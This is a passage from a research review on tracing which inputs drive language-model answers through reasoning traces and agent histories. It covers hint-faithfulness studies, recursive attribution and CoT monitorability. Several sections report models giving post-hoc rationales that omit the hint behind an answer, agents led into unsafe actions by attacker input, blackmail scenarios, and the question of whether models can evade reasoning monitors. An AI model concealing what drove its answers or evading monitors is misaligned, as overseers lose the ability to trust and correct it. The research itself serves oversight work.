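A direct check would compare a tracing method's ranking of the parts of the prompt with the total effect of changing each part, measured on newly generated traces. The papers on CAGE, FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and VTRACE do not report this comparison. Wei and colleagues do not report it either, but they do distinguish effects within one recorded trace from effects on the range of traces a model might write. They study a single trace because it is the one the user sees, and because generating new traces takes far more computation than rescoring an old one. The closest test is the attention-blocking experiment of Dong and colleagues, which did not compare parts of the prompt.

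Such a comparison could show how many hops a method needs. In the earlier example with "X1 = 4821" and "X2 = X1 + 100", changing either fact should change the answer almost every time, so the two deserve roughly equal credit. Only the full calculation came close, splitting the credit 40 to 60. If real models behave like the example, full tracing would do better in tests that use fresh reasoning, even where deletion scores hardly differ.

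Doing 50 new runs per sentence would produce 1,000 traces for a 20-sentence prompt, or 100,000 for a benchmark of 100 such prompts. With 50 runs, a measured rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so detecting small effects would take more runs. Variable chains would be a good first test because they need little compute. Their traces are short, and replacing the starting value should change the answer on nearly every run, so a few runs per assignment would be enough.

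## Does the same loss of sources occur in agents and long conversations?

A reasoning trace is only one kind of text that a model writes and later reads. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that models in conversations usually condition on their own past replies as well as the user's messages. Agents, models that work through a task in many steps, also call tools such as a booking database and read the results. Suppose a user gives a date, the assistant puts it in a plan, and a later reply relies on the plan. The plan is then a mediator, just as a trace is, and the user's message may have little direct effect on the reply.

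Tang, Barke and Agarwal call the result "provenance collapse" in *Tokengeist* (2026). Flat attribution gives the original source a low score because the model already used its content in an earlier message and no longer has to attend to the source. The earlier messages absorb the attribution, just as the reasoning trace does.

### A refund claim in an airline conversation

Their main example comes from TauBench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In message 28, an airline's agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The customer had given a user ID in message 3, and a series of lookups with that ID led to a booking record in message 9 showing that the customer had insurance. In message 23, the customer gave a health reason for cancelling. In message 24, the agent combined the booking record with the health reason and concluded that the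 customer was eligible.

Flat attribution gave its highest score to message 27, the database's confirmation of the cancellation. That record contains nothing about insurance, so a person couldn't use it to check the refund claim. Flat attribution also missed both of the customer's messages. The record came immediately before the claim, so both the distance to the real sources and the steps in between may have contributed to the error.

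### How Tokengeist searches backwards

Tokengeist starts from the claim and uses a base method, such as averaged attention, to score every sentence in the earlier messages. Each message receives the score of its best sentence. The search keeps the three highest-scoring messages, and what it does next depends on the type of message:

- It stops at a user or system message, which it treats as an original source.
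- From a tool result, it follows a fixed link to the call that requested it, then scores the messages before that call.
- It makes any other assistant message the new target and scores everything before it.

The search goes back at most eight steps. It then removes any link that scores less than 85% as high as the strongest link from the same message.

The output is a graph of which messages depend on which. Unlike CAGE, Walker and Ewetz's method for a single response, it doesn't estimate how much each source contributed. The 85% rule can also remove a necessary source. Suppose each line in the earlier example with "X1 = 4821" and "X2 = X1 + 100" were a separate message. The answer drew 0.8 of its credit from the second reasoning step and 0.1 from the first, so the search would keep only the link to the second step. That step drew 0.6 from "X2 = X1 + 100" and 0.4 from the first reasoning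 step, so the search would again keep only the larger link and lose "X1 = 4821".

Like CAGE, the search also traces the sources of everything in an intermediate step, including parts that the claim did not use.

### Results on MTCABench

Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a benchmark of 3,970 target passages from 685 conversations in which assistants use tools. TauBench supplied 576 of the conversations and ConFETTI supplied 109. GPT-5.4 chose the passages, and four language models each drew a graph of the messages behind every passage. A majority vote usually decided which graph to use. People checked only a small part of the benchmark: one person settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph, and three people reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's original graphs and accepted 95%. Tang and colleagues caution that matching these graphs does not mean matching the model's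 internal causal structure.

The experiments used four open-weight models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. Source recall is the share of end points in a reference graph that a method finds, where end points are messages that depend on nothing earlier. Applying averaged attention recursively raised source recall from 11–38% to 82–94%. Edge F1 measures how well a method recovers the links between messages, and penalises both missing and incorrect links. For passages that depend on a chain of messages, flat methods stayed below 35% edge F1, while recursion reached about 70%. Passages with several independent sources were harder, and recursion with attention reached only 52%, compared with 23% for flat attention.

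Source recall counts only the end points of the reference graphs as sources. This excludes every tool result, because a tool result depends on its call. In the airline conversation, the message with the user ID counts as a source, but the booking record that showed the insurance does not. High source recall therefore means mainly that the search got back to what the user said.

Recall also rises when a method selects more messages. Flat attribution could select at most three, while Tokengeist's graphs contained about 18 on average for TauBench, where conversations average 27 messages. But Node F1, which penalises wrongly selected messages, also rose on TauBench, from 24% to 68% with Llama-3.1-8B, so selecting more messages can't explain the whole improvement.

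### Separating recursion from the tool link

Tokengeist always links a tool result to its call. The annotators had to follow the same rule, so the link is correct by construction whenever the search reaches the right tool result. Any flat method could add this link without recursion, so Tang and colleagues tested flat attribution with the link added to measure how much it contributes. The table shows their results for averaged attention, as means over the four models.

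| | Flat | Flat with tool link | Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge F1, ConFETTI | 38% | 57% | 70% |
| Edge F1, TauBench | 19% | 30% | 53% |
| Source recall, ConFETTI | 34% | 52% | 92% |
| Source recall, TauBench | 15% | 16% | 87% |

The link accounts for more than half of the gain in Edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench, where the chains are longer. It adds almost nothing to source recall on TauBench, partly because it leads to a tool call, which usually depends on an earlier message and so is rarely an end point itself.

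Recursion also helped other base methods, though the gains varied widely. ContextCite, which removes text instead of reading attention, improved from 38% to 66% in Edge F1 on ConFETTI. On TauBench, AttnTrace, which repeatedly samples parts of the context, improved only from 8.7% to 9.2% with the smallest model, but from 9.2% to 34.2% with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

One control used only the similarity between passages of text and ignored the model. Recursion raised its source recall from 59% to 81% on ConFETTI and from 40% to 77% on TauBench. A method can therefore find most of the benchmark's sources without information about what influenced the model. The links between messages were harder to find this way, with an Edge F1 of 37% on ConFETTI and 15% on TauBench.

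Tang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of intermediate steps from that of distance in messages. Among sources within four messages of the passage, flat attention found 65% of those one step away on ConFETTI but 30% of those two or three steps away. On TauBench the figures were 59% and 21%, so intermediate steps matter even when the source is close. But distance had a similar effect. For sources one step away but ten or more messages back, flat attention found 32% on ConFETTI and 19% on TauBench. They conclude that distance matters far less than steps, but this conclusion relies on nearby sources four or more steps away, a group they describe as too small to interpret.

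### Attribution by the model that wrote the transcript

In the main tests, the models read transcripts that they had not written. In TauBench, for example, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages. A different model's attention shows how that model connects the messages when reading them, which may differ from what influenced GPT-4.1 when it wrote them.

Tang and colleagues therefore had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the assistant's messages in ConFETTI and part of TauBench, while keeping the user's messages and the tool results. Each rewritten tool call had to match the original, because otherwise the recorded result would not fit the call. The rewritten calls matched in 44% to 51% of cases. The researchers then scored only the passages whose entire chain the model had written itself, which left 242 to 398 passages for each model and dataset.

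Recursion still did better in every comparison. With Llama and averaged attention, it raised Edge F1 from 53% to 83% on ConFETTI and from 32% to 59% on TauBench. However, flat source recall on ConFETTI was already 70%, twice its level in the main test, probably partly because the selection favoured short chains, where less attribution can be lost.

The researchers also confirmed that attention computed from Llama's finished transcripts almost exactly matched the attention during generation. This rules out one kind of error, but they did not change a source and rerun the conversation to see whether the claim changed.

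### Evidence from agents' actions

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, found a similar loss with leave-one-out. They used language models and human review to label the root cause of an agent's action in 1,351 runs. Leave-one-out ranked the cause of an unsafe action first 85% of the time when it came immediately before the action, and 37% of the time when other steps came between them. For refusals, the figures were 95% and 45%.

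For some unsafe actions, they also labelled the steps that spread an attacker's influence and the later steps that carried out the action. Leave-one-out ranked 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the action in its top three, but only 21% to 29% of the steps that spread the attack. Absorption would predict this, since the later steps remain in the text when an earlier one is removed.

An alternative to tracing backwards is to reveal the history in order. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score each step *C*ᵢ by how much it raises the log-probability of the final action *a* when it first appears:

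$$g_i = \log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

A source then gets its score before any later step can repeat it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this method helped with ordinary actions that served the user's task. When other steps intervened, the method ranked the root cause first 47% of the time, compared with 12% for leave-one-out. But for refusals, it ranked the root cause first only 13% of the time, compared with 45% for leave-one-out. One possible reason is that a source may not make the action likely until later steps give it a purpose, in which case those steps get the credit.

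Some attribution failures may occur because the question doesn't specify which part of an action to explain. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while an earlier request supplied the reservation number. ContextCite and leave-one-out, which do not take a question as input, ranked the labelled source first in 32% to 45% of cases. Small models stood in for GPT-4.1 in these tests, and this substitution may also have lowered the scores.

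Their own method takes the question into account. They measured it with mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With the same history and action, replacing a specific question with a general one lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.51. Tokengeist can start from a specific phrase, but after the first step it cannot target one aspect of a message.

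### When a summary replaces the history

Long tasks can produce more text than a model can read at once, so many agent systems replace older messages with a summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, point out that the summary is then the agent's only record of those messages. A deleted message has no direct effect on later actions, and flat attribution cannot score it. Recursive attribution could trace its influence only if the system had saved the original messages and the researcher attributed the summary to them.

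Even then, there may be no source to find. Min and Chen examined 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them the agent made its mistake by following a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output and 3 contradicted a tool output. In one run, the user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for.

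A trace of that mistake should show that the meaning changed in the summary. By default, Tokengeist keeps up to three earlier messages whenever it explains an assistant message, however weak their scores, so it would assign sources even to an invented entry. Min and Chen instead check each entry when the system writes the summary and delete any without a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. Across two benchmarks and two models, this raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%.

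### From messages to reasoning traces

Conversations and reasoning traces lose sources for the same reason. The results from agents make it more likely that absorption is a general problem, since it appears with both attention and removal methods. But these results do not show how well recursion would work on a reasoning trace. About 96% of the passages in MTCABench have a tool call in their chain, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of long chains from that of tool use, and most of the traces discussed so far contain no tool calls.

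Conversations also come divided into messages with known authors, and new information can arrive at any point from a user or a tool. A trace is continuous text, so the researcher has to decide where each step ends. Tang and colleagues leave open what it would mean to recurse into a fragment of a message.

In the variable-chain task, Tokengeist would stop as soon as it reached the user's message, which contains the assignments and all the filler. It would score 100% on source recall without showing which statements mattered. When Tang and colleagues compared the selected text with the exact passages in the reference graphs, recursion with averaged attention scored only 34% to 48%.

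## Does the input's influence pass through the reasoning or around it?

Recursive attribution reassigns the trace's credit to whatever influenced the trace. This is justified only if the answer depends on the trace. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the remark "A professor thinks the answer is B", and the model writes four sentences about the facts in the question, then answers B. If the remark determined the answer and the four sentences only justified it, the trace might still get 90% of the credit because B appears in its last line. Recursion would then pass most of that credit to the facts, and the remark would look like a minor source.

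*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one that the model has fixed before it starts to reason. Fixing an answer early doesn't determine how it reaches the output. A model could choose B at once, end its trace with "so the answer is B", and copy B from there. The trace would then be on the causal path even though its reasoning contributed nothing to the choice of B.

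### Swapping traces between prompts

Zaman and Srivastava measured influence through the reasoning and around it by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer. The Professor hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and the Metadata hint gave it in XML, a format for labelling data. The Black Squares hint marked the option with black squares, after worked examples in which squares marked the right answer. The researchers tested two Llama models and a Gemma model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. They repeated part of the work with Llama-3.3-70B and with Qwen-3-32B in its reasoning mode.

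A common test counts a trace as unfaithful if a hint changes the answer and the trace doesn't acknowledge the hint. At least 80% of the smaller models' traces failed this test. Zaman and Srivastava examined whether these traces still carried the hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer. They measured the indirect effect by pairing the unhinted prompt with the trace written under the hint, and the direct effect by pairing the hinted prompt with the unhinted trace.

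With the Professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was often similar in size, though it was larger for Gemma on two sets and smaller for Llama-3-8B on two. The other hints gave a clearer pattern, with the Metadata hint working mostly directly and the Black Squares hint mostly through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a model can adopt an answer that the metadata gives outright and then rationalise it, but has to use the subtler squares while reasoning.

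A simpler test points to the same conclusion. The researchers kept the hint in the prompt, replaced the silent trace with three dots, and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows how often the answer changed for Qwen-3-32B.

| | OpenbookQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Black Squares | 72% | 47% |
| Professor | 56% | 12% |
| Metadata | 25% | 0% |

But the hints also differ greatly in strength. The Metadata hint switched Qwen's answer on 76% of the StrategyQA questions, and the Black Squares hint on 23%. For Gemma on ARC-Easy, the third set, the figures were 96% and 3%. The Black Squares results therefore come from a much smaller group of questions, perhaps ones on which the model was unsure and relied more on its reasoning. Differences between the questions may explain some of the difference between hint types.

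Under the Metadata hint, Qwen-3-32B's indirect effects were negative, meaning that the trace it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than the trace it wrote without the hint did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that traces in reasoning models may suppress implicit hints. The model still gave the hinted answer when the hint was in the prompt, so the hint's influence must have gone around the trace and outweighed the trace's effect. The trace written without the hint had already led to a different answer, so the hinted answer probably had little probability to lose.

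The indirect effect is imperfect evidence about reasoning, because many of the swapped traces state their conclusion. One example question is whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, Llama-3-style step-by-step reasoning leads to "No". With the Professor hint, the trace says that the flowing mercury will pull the coin along, and ends with "So, the answer is: A) Yes". A model that reads this trace after the unhinted prompt can copy the last line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a completed chain tend to follow its answer text rather than retrace its steps. A trace written to justify an answer that the hint had already fixed could therefore have a large indirect effect.

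Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoided much of this problem by moving only the beginning of a trace to a prompt without the hint. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose one trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence, attached the part before the cut to the unhinted prompt, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they included more sentences, and no single sentence was responsible. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

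This is better evidence that a hint can work through the reasoning, since the rise began well before the conclusion. But the researchers selected traces that had reached the hinted answer. Even without a hint, a trace that ends in a wrong answer is likely to lean towards that answer before reaching it. Repeating the test with unhinted traces that ended in the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise the hint caused.

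### Is an omission a sign of unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace which leaves out a hint may be incomplete instead of unfaithful. A trace compresses a large, distributed computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. To test the idea, they sampled 128 traces for each hinted question. If *n* of these switched to the hinted answer and *c* of the *n* acknowledged the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* traces acknowledges it is

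$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

averaged over questions. With the Professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. It barely rose with *k* for the other two hints in the smaller models, though it rose for all three in Qwen-3-32B. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, on the grounds that extra samples would not help if the model were truly unfaithful.

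But the measure rises with *k* whenever traces acknowledge the hint at a rate above zero. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 traces would include at least one acknowledgement 89% of the time. When Gemma wrote a single trace per question, it acknowledged the Professor hint in 17% to 20% of the switched cases, so a high figure at *k* = 16 is expected. For the Metadata hint on ARC-Easy, the rate was 10 in 2,282, which would give only a 7% chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava answer a similar objection by saying that chance would produce similar growth for every hint, but these base rates differ enough to make one curve steep and the other nearly flat. The curves therefore show how often traces acknowledge each hint, but not why some traces omit it.

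The measure also depends on a weak judge. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b to decide whether a trace contained an acknowledgement that the hint had influenced the answer. On 100 cases that they also labelled themselves, the judge had 36% precision, 31% recall and 80% agreement with their labels. These figures imply that the researchers found 16 acknowledgements, of which the judge found 5, and that it wrongly flagged 9 other traces. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researchers 84% of the time. False positives matter especially for faithful@*k*, since one flagged trace among 16 is enough to count as success.

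Missed acknowledgements could also have put traces in the silent group by mistake. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test on traces without any of the hint's words, and the pattern held. They appear to have used the same filter in the swapping experiment, because they left out Qwen with the Professor hint on OpenbookQA for lack of traces without those words. The evidence for an indirect effect is therefore stronger than the evidence from faithful@*k*, and it is more relevant to attribution. Credit can pass through a trace that never names its source if the source changed what the model wrote and that change affected the answer.

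### Answers that settle early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a model's internal state and its text reveal about its answer as it reasons. They trained probes (small classifiers that read hidden states) to predict the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the beginning of a trace. They also cut traces short and made the model answer, and had another model read the same text and report whether it indicated a choice.

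On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the reader's accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so its text lagged behind its internal state even on the harder questions.

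In one history question, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the beginning, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. Stopping the reasoning once confidence reached 95% kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

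The probe's high confidence can still be temporary. On a question about Python, it reached 90% confidence in the answer for Python 2. The model then noted in its trace that the question was about Python 3, and both the trace's answer and the probe's prediction changed. Words that signal backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation were about twice as frequent per step in traces where the probe's confidence was not steadily high, which suggests that these words often reflect real uncertainty.

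*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* locates the moment of settling more precisely. Its researchers cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence *p*ᵢ. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to appear suddenly. Across four datasets, the boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The paper calls the rest of the trace "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the final answer.

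The researchers tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from the 2025 AIME. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the trace, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is uneven because the first condition removes any later text that might correct an error, while the second keeps the early reasoning intact.

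It also shows that the tail can affect the answer. Changing half of the tail's numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, although cutting the tail off had left the answer as it was. Probably the tail repeats the result, and the model uses that copy when it is there. An attribution method can therefore give the tail a high score that correctly describes the last step, even though the model could have answered without the tail. That score would mislead a user who wants to know which steps produced the result.

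Neither of these studies shows by itself that the prompt's influence bypasses the trace. A probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but the model may not use it. A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop, which may differ from what it would say after reasoning further. Some researchers have therefore altered the internal signal. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes removing the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to the answer's token. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and in 55% for a 32-billion-parameter model on a logic test. The effect on the logic test peaked in the late layers, where the direction affects the output almost directly, so the result is better evidence of how the model expresses an answer than of when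 it chose it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies how models decide whether to call a tool. A probe could read the decision early, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Pushing the hidden states along the decision's direction reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the new reasoning trace often rationalised the reversal. This is causal evidence for an early decision. But because the model wrote a new trace after the push, the experiment measures the total effect, which combines influence through the reasoning with influence around it. To separate the two, the researchers would have to repeat the push while keeping the original trace.

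### Patching the trace's hidden states

*Bypassing the Rationale* reports some of the strongest claims of bypass. Its researchers ran a model with and without reasoning text, then copied hidden states from the run without it into the reasoning positions of the other run. They measured the fall in the answer's log-probability, Δ_cot, and compared it with Δ_ctrl, the fall after the same operation at randomly chosen positions elsewhere. The CoT Mediation Index for a layer is

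$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

with small thresholds to keep noise from producing a score. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching elsewhere lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.5. On StrategyQA, averages over all layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for a Phi model. The 14-billion-parameter phi-4 scored 0.007, while a much smaller Phi model trained for reasoning scored 0.08. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the index was close to zero for almost every question.

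These figures are weak evidence that models ignore their own reasoning. The researchers put the chain-of-thought text in the prompt, along with the reference answer, instead of having the models write it. For StrategyQA, the text was facts and sub-questions from the dataset. For TruthfulQA, it was only "Let's think step by step", so there was no reasoning to ignore. The tests covered 20 StrategyQA questions and 10 TruthfulQA questions.

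The researchers warn that the index can also be low when a model does use the reasoning text. If attention moves the relevant information to other positions in an early layer, patching the reasoning positions in a later layer has no effect. This matters particularly for averages over all layers, since a model might read the reasoning in only a few of them. An index of zero can also mean that other positions, such as those of the question, matter just as much as the reasoning.

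The results on school mathematics problems varied much more, from 0 to 0.87 over 20 problems, and were generally higher where the problem needed more computation. The prompts for these problems did contain full solutions, but the model was DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot not built for reasoning. Even so, the variation within one model suggests that a single average per model can hide large differences between problems.

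### Answers that depend on the steps

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained a separate probe for every position, layer and variable. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its trace, the best probe read A correctly 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess among ten digits. During the trace, accuracy reached 97%. In all nine models tested on this problem type, A became readable only during the trace. The intermediate value B was partly readable before the trace, with accuracies between 29% and 67%.

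They then replaced hidden states with those from a run on a different problem. Doing this at certain positions in the trace often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, but doing it in the prompt had little effect. The influence was also mostly local, with each result depending on the equation just before it or on the last place where the model had written the value it needed.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the traces faithfully reflect the computation. But they kept the words of the trace fixed during patching, so the weak effect they found for the prompt is only its direct effect, as in flat attribution. They say they did not study the prompt's influence on the trace. The two experiments together still support tracing credit back on these problems, because the answer wasn't readable before the trace and the final step depended on the steps before it. The worked examples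 in the prompt showed the models which steps to write, so the results may not carry over to traces that a model organises by itself.

Resampling doesn't require hidden states or a fixed continuation. The sentence-swapping test in *Thought Anchors* scores sentence *S*ᵢ by how far the final answers shift when another sentence, *T*ᵢ, takes its place:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

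*D*_KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and *A* and *A*′ are the answers with and without *S*ᵢ. The condition excludes replacements with a similar meaning. The main experiments used 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 10 problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, which overlooks that a leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, which later led it to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed that accuracy fell until sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal this improvement, because the model had chosen a better plan but not yet carried it out.

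Sentences that calculate had the largest effect on forced answers, while sentences that plan or express doubt had the largest effect under resampling. A commitment boundary found with forced answers may therefore fall on a calculation that an earlier plan had already made likely. A recursive method that gives most of its credit to the boundary sentence would need to trace that sentence back to the plan.

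The same paper estimates direct effects by blocking attention to one sentence and measuring the change in each later one. The rank correlation between these estimates and the resampling results averaged only 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. Noise and the artificial intervention explain some of the disagreement, but sentences within a trace can evidently rank differently by direct effect than by total effect.

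### Task, model and measure

The interventions leave different things in place, so they can disagree about the same trace.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping traces | The prompt or the trace | The other one | Whether the trace did more than state the answer |
| Replacing the trace with dots | The trace | The prompt | Reasoning that the model used but could do without |
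| Forcing an answer early | The trace's length | The prompt and the sentences so far | Plans that the model has yet to carry out |
| Resampling a sentence | That sentence and everything after it | The prompt and earlier sentences | Ideas that the model brings back later |
| Patching hidden states | Vectors at chosen positions | The words | Information that has moved elsewhere |

Some disagreements come only from the measure. Zaman and Srivastava also tested silent traces by making a model unlearn one reasoning step and checking whether its answer without a trace changed. A change shows that the step reflects knowledge the model relies on, whereas the three-dots test shows whether the model needed the written text. For Llama-3.2-3B with the Professor hint on StrategyQA, 84% of the traces were faithful by the unlearning test and 18% by the three-dots test. The unlearning test applies only if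 the model gives the same answer without the trace, which was true of 56 of the 68 traces. The answer changed for the other 12, so the three-dots test counts those as faithful.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, made a similar choice. They looked for internal features active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, then removed those features from the direct run. In five models, this lowered the answer's probability much more than removing random features did. They included only questions on which the two answers agreed, so a trace could score high for faithfulness even if the model didn't need it. The result is evidence that the trace describes the model's reasons, but not that the prompt influences the answer through the trace.

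Tests that edit the reasoning text can also underestimate how much a model depends on its reasoning. In scenarios where a model might blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Handwritten sentences and ones taken from other traces had effects close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A model may ignore or correct text that doesn't fit, so an answer that stays the same after a crude edit doesn't prove that the input's influence bypassed the reasoning.

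The task matters even when the model and measure stay the same, as DeepSeek-R1's figures of 0.417 and 0.012 show. Kudo and colleagues describe the same pattern in an earlier study by Kyle Cox, where a probe could predict answers to sports questions before the trace began but struggled with logical deduction. The model matters too. Gemma 4 settled much earlier than gpt-oss-20b on the same four datasets and with the same measure. Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 models on MMLU and could generally read the answer at the start more accurately in the larger ones.

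*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that model family matters more than task difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. Differences in their samples probably explain much of this disagreement. The boundary study excluded every problem that the model could solve without a reasoning trace, which are the easy cases where the mismatch on MMLU was largest.

Recursive attribution is safest on problems that the model can't solve without writing out the steps, such as the arithmetic chains. It is riskiest on recall questions and blunt hints, because the answer may be available before the trace begins. A researcher can check a particular case by testing all four combinations of two prompts and two traces, with the conclusions removed from the traces so that the model can't copy them. If changing only the prompt has nearly the full effect, as it often did with the Metadata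 hint, the researcher should credit the changed part of the prompt directly.

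## Does the reasoning text name the inputs that drove the answer?

An input's influence on the answer can be missed in two ways. An attribution method may fail to trace the answer back to the input, which is the problem CAGE and FlashTrace address. The input may also shape the reasoning without the model stating that it did. An attribution method might still find such an input, because it measures influence rather than wording, but someone who read the whole reasoning text would not.

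A model articulates the influence of a patient's sex if it writes in its trace, for example, that one diagnosis is less likely because the patient is a man. If the trace opens with "the patient is a 61-year-old male" and never mentions the patient's sex again, the model has only repeated the input, which does not count as articulation here.

### Repeating a hint and citing it

Most early evidence comes from adding hints to questions and checking whether models acknowledge them. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the models acknowledged some kinds of hint as rarely as 25% of the time.

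Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of misleading hint. In the 10,506 responses that gave the hinted answer instead of the correct one, he searched the trace and the final answer separately for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked". In 55.4% of cases only the trace contained a keyword, in 32.4% both did, in 11.8% neither did, and in 0.5% only the answer did. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have found no keyword in about two-thirds of them. gpt-oss-120b used a keyword in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

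These figures suggest much more openness than the earlier 25%, but a keyword shows only that the model repeated something. When the hint came from a professor, about 97% of the traces contained a keyword. In a companion study of almost the same responses, Young had a language model judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and it judged that 54% of the traces with professor hints did. Some keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", can also appear for unrelated reasons.

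Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, counted an input as articulated only if the model cited it as a reason or explicitly dismissed it as one. They had seven models decide on job candidates, loans and university admissions, and changed one detail of each application at a time. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application, then approved it when a sentence about the applicant's religion changed but the finances stayed the same. In one trace the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and in the other it said other strengths outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

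A model's decisions can vary from run to run, so some of these decisions would have changed anyway, and the reasoning for those didn't need to mention religion. The model therefore didn't necessarily leave out religion in 88% of the decisions that religion influenced. To interpret an articulation rate, researchers need to know how often the input affected the decision.

### The argument that necessary reasoning is revealing

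In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed a limit on what can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning text. As Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) summarise the argument in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, if a model can reach an answer without writing anything, its trace may be a justification added afterwards, and it need not include the real reason. But if the model can't do the computation in a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token), it has to write the steps down, where a reader can see them.

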